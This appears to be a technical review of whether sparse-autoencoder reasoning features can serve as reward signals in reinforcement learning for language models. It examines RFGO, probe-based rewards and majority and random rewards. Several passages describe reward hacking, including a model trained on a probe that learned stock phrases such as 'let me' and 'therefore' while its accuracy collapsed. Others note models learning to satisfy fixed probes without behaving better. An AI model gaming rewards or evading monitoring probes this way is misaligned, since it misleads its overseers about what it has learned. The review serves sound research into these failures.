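| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 25953 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 53.0 | 4,200 |
| 46691 | 56.7 | 94.2 | 54.0 | 4,200 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |

Six of the seven features raised all three scores, but the gains are small in absolute terms. The largest gain on AIME was four problems out of 30, and four of the features gained only one problem there. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the researchers had picked most of these features for their effect on the same 500 problems. AIME and GPQA avoid this problem, but every feature is compared with the same run without steering, so an unusually low score in that run would make all the features look better than they are. Amplifying an unrelated feature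 by the same amount would have shown how much of the gain is specific to reasoning features.

Longer answers can't fully explain the higher scores. Feature 16778 lengthened answers on MATH-500 by a fifth but raised the score by less than a point, while feature 61104 had the best AIME score and slightly shortened answers on all three benchmarks.

Even if the gains are real, they show the effect of artificially raising a feature's activation, while RFGO depends on what the feature's ordinary activation indicates. A feature that makes the model write "wait" may well improve accuracy by prompting the model to recheck its work, but it could fire just as strongly when the check that follows is useless. Ma and colleagues also point to earlier work in which simple changes to the wording and length of answers raised benchmark scores considerably.

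Galichin and colleagues also looked for the features in a Llama model that had not been trained on reasoning. None of the 46 features they had verified by hand appeared in an SAE for that model. Further training of the SAE on reasoning text produced only 4 per cent of them, but between 51 and 60 per cent appeared when the model had also been trained on reasoning. The word "wait" in the text is therefore not enough to produce these features, and the model apparently has to write this way itself. This result fits features that track real self-checking, but it also fits features that only track when the model is about to use the language of self-checking.

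### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues tested whether words alone can activate reasoning features. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning data set, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They found the words on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text. They usually added three words, either at the start of the passage, scattered through it or in place of other words. A feature that tracked reasoning should hardly have reacted, because adding three words to a passage of web text doesn't make it an argument.

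In the 14 main combinations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active. Across all 22 combinations, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the range was 43 to 96 per cent.

These percentages include weak reactions, because the researchers counted any reliable shift of at least 0.2 standard deviations. They also judged each feature by whichever way of inserting words had the strongest effect, which raises the percentages further. Large shifts, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred in 23 to 66 per cent of the features in the main combinations, with an average of 44 per cent. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8 per cent of the features shifted that much. Words alone therefore strongly activate many of these features, but the share varies a lot between models.

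In the SAE where Galichin and colleagues had found their reasoning features, inserted words activated 77 per cent of the candidates with one data set and 59 per cent with the other. Ma and colleagues did not choose these candidates with ReasonScore, so they may not be the same features. Still, ReasonScore chooses features by their activity around ten words, which is unlikely to make them less dependent on words.

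Features that passed this test went through a harder one, in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, searched for counterexamples. It used passages that activated a feature to form a hypothesis about what the feature responded to, then wrote passages without reasoning and paraphrases of real reasoning. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds per feature.

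None of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal tone of "We are given".

The test is severe, though, because with ten rounds to search, Gemini could probably find exceptions for almost any feature, including ones with an uncontroversial meaning. The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues described, for example, missed some apostrophes. A few tailor-made counterexamples also do not show how often a feature misfires on ordinary solutions, which is what matters for a reward. The result is good evidence that these features are not exact detectors of reasoning, but they could still be rough indicators of it.

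Ma and colleagues also steered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with its top three features, at the same relative strength that Galichin and colleagues had used. The AIME score was 26.7 per cent without steering, and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with the three features. The GPQA Diamond score fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. The largest fall was 24 points, although the paper's abstract calls such changes minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that steering damaged the model's output, for example by keeping it from stating a usable answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the features represent, and Ma and colleagues don't consider steering a reliable test of that.

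### Why sparsity may favour stock phrases

A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation for why SAEs might pick up words like "wait" more easily than reasoning. It describes the activations during reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here v_1 is the direction of the cue, which is the same in every argument, and a is its strength. The vector g is the part that changes with the argument and its phrasing. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and b is its strength. The SAE chooses the feature values z to minimise

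$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The columns of W are the k directions, so without the second term the SAE could reconstruct h perfectly. The second term penalizes activity, which moves every entry of z towards zero by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Take a = b = 1, 100 varying directions and λ = 0.4, which makes the threshold 0.2. The cue occupies a single entry of size 1, and this shrinks to 0.8. The varying part has just as much energy (the sum of its squared entries) on average, but spread over 100 entries with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about five of them exceed the threshold, and these shrink too. The theorem limits the share of the varying part's energy that the SAE recovers on average:

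$$\text{share} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With these numbers, u = 0.4 × 10/2 = 2, and the limit is 0.798 × 0.135/2 = 0.054, or about 5 per cent. The SAE recovers exactly 1.2 per cent of the varying part and 0.8² = 64 per cent of the cue's energy. If the varying part had 10 directions instead of 100, the SAE would recover 32 per cent of it.

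The theorem shows that an SAE can keep the cue and lose nearly everything else, even when its features include all the right directions. But it assumes that cues occupy one direction and reasoning occupies many. If soundness had a fixed direction, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps a cue such as "wait". The theorem is best read as motivation for the experiments, which is how Ma and colleagues present it.

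The 5 per cent figure also doesn't carry over to RFGO, whose SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps the K most active features at each token. A second theorem in the paper covers this kind of SAE and limits the share to

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

Bhalla and colleagues keep 20 features per token on average. With K = 20 and 100 varying directions, the limit is 250 per cent, so it has no effect. The SAE would keep more than half of the varying part's energy. With 1,000 directions, the limit is 34 per cent. The bias towards stock phrases may therefore be much weaker in RFGO's SAE than the worked example suggests.

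### Finished solutions and filler words

Features can also respond to whether a solution looks finished. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward GRPO rollouts and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed them. They measured how well the two classes separated with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when classes overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, and rose to 0.79 on a map drawn from only the features that individually told the classes apart. The researchers acknowledge that a high score was likely whatever the features mean, because they chose features that separated these examples and then measured separation on the same examples.

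Simpler cues also partly distinguished high-reward rollouts from the others. A classifier that only counted words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out examples. Another classifier reached 0.70 using only each rollout's length, whether it had closed its reasoning section and whether it contained a boxed answer. Of the high-reward rollouts, 99 per cent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the others. A general-purpose SAE that was not trained on these rollouts barely separated the classes, with a silhouette score of 0.012.

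Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. They give good evidence that the separation does not prove there is a feature for sound reasoning, but weaker evidence that completeness is the main alternative explanation. The text classifier still reached 0.83 after they deleted words related to answers and structure, so other vocabulary must also separate the classes, perhaps because the problems differed in topic. The 0.70 figure is uncertain by 0.20 either way, and all the results come from small single runs.

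In an all-wrong group, a feature for completeness would score a rollout that boxes the wrong answer 58 above one that reached its length limit before giving an answer. That ranking may be sensible, but it doesn't reflect whether the steps were valid. The feature that fires on "The final answer is", whose ReasonScore rose during the GRPO run behind RFGO, could easily have this effect.

Filler words are a more direct concern, because *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports features that fire on them in RFGO's own temporal SAE. During training on single hard problems, the ReasonScore of the feature for "Therefore", "so" and "they" rose steadily, with a correlation of +0.83 between score and training step. The score of a feature that fires mainly on "is" also rose, with a correlation of +0.44. On easy and medium problems, both features lost ReasonScore,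 with correlations between −0.47 and −0.59. Training on medium problems instead strengthened a feature for words that name an operation, such as "Multiplying" and "substituting".

Training on the whole set of hard problems strengthened 35 features that training on the other sets did not. The equivalent counts were 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Some of the 35 make the model more likely to write words such as "implies", "assume" and "necessarily", and the researchers interpret these features as elements of advanced proof. However, they identified the features from the words the features promote, which is again evidence about vocabulary. They think the features they could not interpret this way are most likely statistical artefacts.

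### The case for a rough indicator

Cue words and reasoning often occur together, and Ma and colleagues don't treat them as opposites. People mostly write "therefore" when they are inferring something, so a feature for the word can pick out the arguments in a large collection of web pages quite well. The feature is much less useful within a rollout group, where all eight rollouts already reason about the same problem. A rollout that uses "therefore" twice as often may contain twice as many inferences, or it may contain the same number and just mark them with the word more often.

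Neither Ma and colleagues nor Nagilla and colleagues tested a temporal SAE. Features that stay steady over a passage should react less to three stray words, so inserted words would probably activate a smaller share of RFGO's features.

However, a feature that stays active throughout a passage may still be tracking a formal or confident tone, which also lasts for a whole passage. Tone explained many of the features that had not responded to inserted words. ReasonScore then selects features from the temporal SAE that are active around certain words, which brings back some of the dependence on individual words that temporal training had reduced. The RFGO paper also found more features that peak on structural tokens in the temporal SAE than in the other kind, 989 against 217. Running Ma and colleagues' tests on RFGO's features would resolve much of this uncertainty and, by their estimate, would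 take about three hours on one graphics processor.

The best argument for RFGO is still that its score only has to rank rollouts somewhat better than chance. Activations do carry some information about correctness. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used activations from late in a solution to predict whether the model would answer a GSM8K problem correctly, with an average AUC of about 0.83 (chance is 0.5).

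But this predictor learned from solutions whose results the researchers had checked, whereas RFGO's feature weights come from activity around reasoning words. Some of the predictor's success may also come from recognising hard problems, which doesn't help rank answers to a single problem. In a uniform group, all the answers have the same result, so predicting the result can't rank them.

How much a weak correlation helps also depends on what else raises the score. Suppose that, within groups, the feature score correlates at 0.1 with soundness and at 0.5 with the density of connecting words, and that soundness and density are unrelated. Unlike random errors, the preference for connecting words would not cancel out over many groups, because it points the same way in every group. It would accumulate along with the preference for soundness and remain five times as strong.

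Researchers could directly measure whether feature scores correlate with soundness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends PRM800K for checking steps. This large dataset labels individual steps as correct or incorrect in solutions to problems from MATH, which is also the source of RFGO's training problems. Researchers could take pairs of wrong solutions to the same problem and count how often the one that stays sound for longer has the higher feature score. A result near 50 per cent would mean that RFGO's ranking of wrong answers is unrelated to their validity. Even 60 per cent would count in RFGO's favour, provided that it held when the paired solutions had the same number of connecting words.

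## What happens when a model is trained on a proxy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can learn faster from a proxy that ranks only 60 per cent of pairs correctly than from a perfectly accurate reward, if the proxy separates the model's answers more clearly.

### Accuracy and spread

Accuracy here is the share of pairs of answers that a reward puts in the right order. Spread is the variance of the reward over the answers that the model would write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers, y and y′:

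$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

A reward can rank every pair of responses correctly and still have almost no variance if its values lie close together. For a 0/1 verifier, the variance V is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt. V is 0.25 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.0099 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

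Razin and colleagues prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes training time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), with V averaged over the training prompts. If every prompt had p = 0.01, this minimum would be about three times as long as with p = 0.5, and the actual time could be much longer. The same limit applies to the true reward when the model trains on a proxy. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but real training estimates gradients from samples.

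A second theorem is that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order. It applies to a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. The inaccurate reward in the proof gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others, so the order of the others hardly matters. Building such a reward requires knowing a good answer, so the theorem doesn't justify inaccurate rewards in general.

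The experiments are closer to ordinary practice. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to give answers that people would prefer, with a high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. They compared five proxies, the true reward, and a compressed version of the true reward that kept the ranking but shrank the differences:

| Reward | Variance | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly |
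|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the most spread | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy with the least spread | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation means little, because there were only seven rewards and the researchers had built one to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

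The proxies' advantage did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. In another experiment, the proxy with the most spread had the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise more than with other proxies.

The extreme case of this argument is a group in which every answer is wrong. The verifier grades the final answers correctly, but its rewards have no spread, so the model could learn more from even a mediocre proxy. However, the experiments above used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so any score that varies within the group gets enough spread, even random numbers. The case for a proxy under GRPO therefore depends almost entirely on its accuracy.

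### Why a correlation can fail during training

Accuracy measured before training describes the answers that the model wrote before training. The definition of a correlated proxy in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it, makes this explicit:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{P - \bar P}{\sigma_P}\cdot\frac{R - \bar R}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

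P is the proxy reward, R is the true reward, and the bars and sigmas are their means and standard deviations over the behaviour of the reference model π_ref. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a model with a lower true reward than the reference model.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, and the proxy gives 1 to those with careful-sounding phrases and 0 to the rest:

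| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| With the phrases | 40 | 10 |
| Without the phrases | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between proxy and soundness is 0.6. Keeping only the solutions that score 1 would raise the share of sound ones from 50 to 80 per cent. But training changes what the model writes, and adding a phrase is easier than repairing an argument. If the model learns to put the phrases into every solution and changes nothing else, all 100 will score 1 but only 50 will be sound. Since every solution then gets the same score, training on the proxy can't correct the model if its reasoning gets worse.

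Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) observed something close to this in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must write an equation that reaches a target using each of three or four given numbers once. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent.

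They then made the probe's score the only reward and continued training for 100 steps. In a run that started from a model already trained with the verifier, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the verifier's fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The verifier's score stayed roughly level for about 30 steps before falling, so a shorter run would have shown little sign of the decline. In a run that started from an earlier version of the model, the probe's score also reached 0.99, and the verifier's fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

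The model in the second run, which was trained on the probe, learned a template. The researchers counted seven kinds of stock phrase and layout, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. In the model trained with the verifier, 15 per cent of rollouts contained at least three of these, and the count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. In the model trained on the probe, every rollout contained at least three, the correlation was 0.03, and 7.7 per cent of answers were correct. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, this model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

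This probe was trained on checked answers and was far more accurate than anyone has shown RFGO's feature score to be. The result is therefore a serious warning for RFGO, particularly since ReasonScore also identifies features that are active around stock words. But the probe supplied the reward for every group, whereas RFGO uses the verifier for mixed groups. The model was also tiny, and the researchers did not repeat the training on their larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

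Training on a proxy can also raise a model's success rate while making some kinds of failure more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots learned to open a drawer using rewards from a model that observed their attempts. They succeeded more often, but they also failed more often by acting on the wrong object. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success at least as much without adding such failures. The proxy reward did not move the policy unusually far from its starting point in KL divergence, so measuring KL would not have revealed the problem.

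But *Correlated Proxies* proves that, however low the correlation is, there are settings in which training on the proxy with a suitable penalty for changing behaviour leads to the best policy. The penalty should keep the model closer to its reference when the correlation is weaker. The proof doesn't establish whether mathematics problems are one of these settings.

### Probes that learned from graded claims

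The best evidence that internal features can serve as a reward comes from work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Checking each claim in a long answer with a web search is slow and expensive, so they wanted a cheaper reward that agreed with such checks.

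The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, extract the factual claims from Gemma's answers and grade each one as supported or not. They used these grades to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma got a new prompt that let it keep, retract or correct the claim. Gemini also graded many of these responses, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. During training, the reward was based on the relevant probe's score, multiplied by the untrained Gemma's two ratings, one for legibility and one for staying on topic.

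The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. If a probe reads the model being trained, that model can raise its score by representing the same text differently. Using a frozen copy prevents this because its activations depend only on the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy also applied their probe to a separate copy, but replaced that copy with the latest version of the model each round. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models soon learned to satisfy a fixed probe on their own activations without behaving better, whereas regularly refitting the probe did improve their behaviour.

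The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but much of this reduction came from how the system was used. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved false claims, and 35 came from inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The system also generated 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations.

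Still, the 10-point improvement is evidence that a model can learn from a feature-based reward, and several checks make it unlikely that the model was simply exploiting the reward. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement did not come merely from making fewer claims. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's 50.9 per cent of the time, and most benchmark scores barely changed. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade everything.

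The main weakness is that the final evaluation used the same grader and tools that had produced the probes' training data. A model that learned to write claims that the grader, Gemini, wrongly accepts would look more truthful. The researchers checked many labels by hand to guard against this. They trained for only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

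Like *Features as Rewards*, RFGO reads a reward from activations, but it lacks the graded examples. The probes in *Features as Rewards* learned to predict whether a claim had been resolved, and the researchers could measure how often they were right. Unlike those probes, RFGO reads the activations of the model being trained, so changes in the model's internal representation can change the score even when the text stays the same.

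Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a comparable proxy for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They trained a small network on pairs of true and false answers to estimate the risk of hallucination from the strength of the model's attention outputs. The reward was the answer's overlap with a reference answer minus this risk. On three models, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 10.7, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points lower than for the strongest competing system. The competing system differs in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the proxy's effect. The reference answer also constrained the reward throughout.

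### Choosing a robot's actions by SAE features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that RFGO uses, on Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The features reflected the task and its current phase, and some were associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers then had the system generate several short sequences of movements at each point and carry out the one with the highest feature score.

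This selection raised the score well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as when the choice was random or the score came from random features. Octo-Base succeeded in all four when it ran normally, and in three of four with the researchers' own sampling procedure.

Four episodes are too few to establish much. If five successes fell at random among eight episodes, a four-to-one split between two sets of four would occur one time in seven. The drop can't be blamed on the SAE features, since random choices did just as badly. No training took place, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from the score. The experiment is useful because of its random-feature control. Without that control, one might have concluded that the SAE score was harmful, when it may have been uninformative.

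### Rewards from confidence and majority answers

Features are only one source of rewards that need no answer key. A model's confidence is another, and so is agreement among its answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare many such rewards. A common confidence reward is the negative average entropy over the T tokens of a rollout, and the usual agreement reward is 1 for rollouts that give the group's most common answer:

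$$r_i^{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_{i,t}, \qquad r_i^{\text{maj}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if answer } i \text{ is the most common one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

RL-ZVP leaves the sign of the advantage to the verifier, but here confidence or agreement decides which rollouts become more likely.

In the original group of eight answers to the primes problem, three rollouts ended in 78, two in 77, two in 58 and one in 75. The majority reward goes to the three that ended in 78. GRPO gives those three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five, including the two correct ones, −0.77. These advantages have a correlation of −0.45 with those from the verifier, so the update pushes partly in the wrong direction.

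The majority reward is even less suitable for groups in which every rollout has the same verifier reward. In an all-wrong group, the most common answer is wrong, so the reward reinforces a mistake whenever the answers differ. In an all-correct group, the answers all agree, so every rollout gets a majority reward of 1 and the rewards are again identical. Confidence usually still differs between rollouts in both kinds of group, but in an all-wrong group, a high-confidence rollout may be one in which the model failed to detect its mistake.

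He and colleagues show that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences. The effect is easy to calculate for a majority answer that stays the same during training. If the model gives that answer with probability p, and the KL penalty has strength β, the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty gives it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

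With p = 3/8 and a strong penalty of β = 0.5, training raises the probability of 78 to 82 per cent and lowers that of the correct answer, 77, from 25 to 7 per cent. With the much weaker penalties of ordinary GRPO runs, the model would give 78 almost every time. If 77 had been the most common answer, the same process would have made the model almost always right.

Across the methods that He and colleagues tested, performance rose and then fell. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on the details of the method. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's preferred answer was wrong on all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that the number of problems matters because an update that sharpens the answer to one problem also changes the answers to others, and these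 changes can add up across a large training set.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to problems on which the majority answer was wrong. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, treating the majority answer as correct. Accuracy improved at first and then dropped sharply. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the drop, because each wrong majority made the same mistake more common in later groups. When the researchers left out the problems with wrong majorities, training stayed stable. Identifying those problems required the true answers, so the method helps explain the collapse more than it helps prevent it.

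They also found that some wrong majorities do more harm than others. Correcting those whose advantages differed most from the verifier's gave the largest improvement. A method that predicts which problems have these majorities and obtains true answers for only 20 per cent of the training samples did better than majority voting alone.

A simulation by Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, shows how the value of a majority reward depends on the model's starting point. It varies the chance that the model's most common answer is right and compares three rewards with no training. The figures are accuracies in per cent and changes in percentage points:

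| Chance that the most common answer is right | No training | Change with random rewards | Further change with majority rewards | Further change with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16.9 | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 |
| 0.35 | 30.0 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +34.8 |
| 0.50 | 44.4 | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 |
| 0.65 | 59.6 | −0.2 | +17.1 | +4.8 |
| 0.80 | 76.2 | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 |

When a model is usually right, nearly all of the gain comes from reinforcing the answers it already gives most often, and a verifier adds little, but the majority reward does harm when the model is usually wrong. This pattern is plausible, but the simulation represents each problem by a single number and leaves out everything a language model might learn about style or method. That omission matters because random rewards do nothing in the simulation but can have large effects on real models.

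### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewards negatively correlated with correctness also helped some models. The same rewards often did not improve models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

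Random rewards can change a model's behaviour even though they are as likely to favour one rollout as another, which makes the average advantage of every rollout zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the clipping in GRPO's objective, which favours whatever the model already does often. For a token with a probability of 0.9 and ε = 0.2, clipping stops decreases at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but its upper limit is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits some of the random decreases in the token's probability but none of the increases.

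When Qwen2.5-Math models were trained with rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct, they wrote more of their solutions in the style of computer code, without running the code. The share of such solutions rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. These models do better on mathematics when they write this way, so their scores rose too.

Researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect verifiers, describes two alternatives. The first is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. The second is that strong models improve under random rewards whatever their family, and that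 the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the role of memory with newly generated calculation problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, it stayed near its starting level or improved slightly and erratically, and with inverted rewards it quickly got worse. This is good evidence that memory explains much of the gain on MATH-500, although training may also have fewer useful habits to amplify on long calculations than on competition problems.

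Other results don't fit an explanation based on memory alone. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that its researchers believe did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, and concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's choices. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the problems with random tokens. When OLMo 2 was trained this way with random rewards, its final accuracy depended strongly on whether the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction alone can apparently bring out useful habits, which random updates may then strengthen.

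Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training on a proxy does not show that the proxy carried useful information. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including uninformative rewards as controls. RFGO needs both checks because it was tested on only one model, from the Qwen2.5-Math family. Its clearest lead is over GRPO on hard problems, where GRPO makes few reward-driven updates. RFGO therefore changes how much the model is updated as well as the direction of the updates, and either change could raise the score.

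A random set of features would make a stricter control than random scores, because it responds to the same properties of the text in every group, such as digits or line breaks, and so pushes the model consistently towards some style. Random scores favour a different kind of rollout each time, so their effects partly cancel out. To match RFGO, the random features should use the same weights as the reasoning features and fire about as often, since features that never fire would give every rollout the same score. If RFGO's features were no better than random ones, they would beat all of 19 random sets only one time in 20. Repeating the comparison on Llama or OLMo, with test problems written after the models' training, would reduce the chance that the gain came from memorised problems or from behaviour specific to Qwen.

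## Using features only where the verifier sees a difference

The second part of RFGO, token weighting, uses the reasoning features in groups with mixed results. In those groups, the verifier's rewards already determine which rollouts should become more likely, so a misleading feature score can do much less harm than in the proxy reward.

### Weighting the tokens of a checked rollout

Token weighting multiplies a rollout's advantage at each token by a number between 0.8 and 1.2. In the calculation that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes, RFGO splits the rollout into K sentences and averages each reasoning feature over each sentence. It does this twice, once with the model in training and once with the frozen reference model. The absolute differences between the two sets of averages add up to D_k, the feature change in sentence k. A token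 t in that sentence gets the weight

$$w_t = \text{clip}\big(e^{\kappa F_t},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big), \qquad F_t = \sum_{r=k}^{K} \gamma^{\,r-k}\,\big(D_r - \bar D\big)$$

Here D̄ is the average change over the rollout's sentences and κ is a positive constant. The sum runs from the token's own sentence to the end of the rollout, because an early choice can affect everything after it. The discount γ halves a change's influence for every 128 tokens of distance.

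Suppose a rollout has three passages of 128 tokens each, so γ is 0.5, and κ is 1. If the feature changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their differences from the average are −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. The discounted sums are −0.175, 0.05 and 0.3, which give weights of 0.84, 1.05 and 1.35, and clipping reduces the last weight to 1.2. If the rollout is one of two correct ones in a group of eight, its advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.45, +1.82 and +2.08 in the three passages. If it is one of the six wrong ones, its advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.48, −0.61 and −0.69.

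Every weight is positive, so token weighting can't turn a penalty into a reward or the reverse. It also can't create a learning signal for a zero-variance group, because any weight times an advantage of zero is zero.

The weight depends on how much the features have changed in either direction, so a passage on which training has suppressed the reasoning features gets as much extra weight as one on which it has strengthened them equally. This could happen often, since the same researchers found that training on hard problems suppressed more reasoning features than training on easy or medium ones. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so all the changes are zero and every weight is 1.

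RFGO also caps the weight at 1 for tokens with a negative advantage whose probability has risen to more than four times its value at sampling. The penalty on these tokens grows with the probability ratio, and GRPO's clipping does not limit it, so a weight above 1 would enlarge it further.

### Comparing tokens with correct and wrong rollouts

SAEPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses the verifier's results to assign credit to tokens within a rollout. It checks whether the model's internal state at a token resembles states in the correct rollouts for the same prompt more than states in the wrong ones, so it needs no list of reasoning features.

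A frozen SAE first converts the activations at every token into features. SAEPO then compares each token with all the tokens in another rollout of the group, using cosine similarity, and takes an average that strongly favours the closest matches. A match of 0.9 counts about 400 times as much as a match of 0.6. The position of the match is irrelevant, so a step can match the same step elsewhere in a longer solution. Averaging these results over the other correct rollouts gives s⁺, and averaging them over the other wrong rollouts gives s⁻. The token's score is

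$$S_t = q\,\big(s_t^{+} - s_t^{-}\big), \qquad q = \frac{2\min(n_+,\,n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts. The balance factor q is 1 when four of eight rollouts are correct and 0.25 when only one is. It gives less weight to comparisons that rest on very few examples of one kind. If a group has no correct rollouts, or no wrong ones, its tokens get no score. A lone correct rollout gets none either, because there is no other correct rollout to compare it with.

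SAEPO standardises the scores over the whole batch and adds twice the result to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 2\,\hat S_t$$

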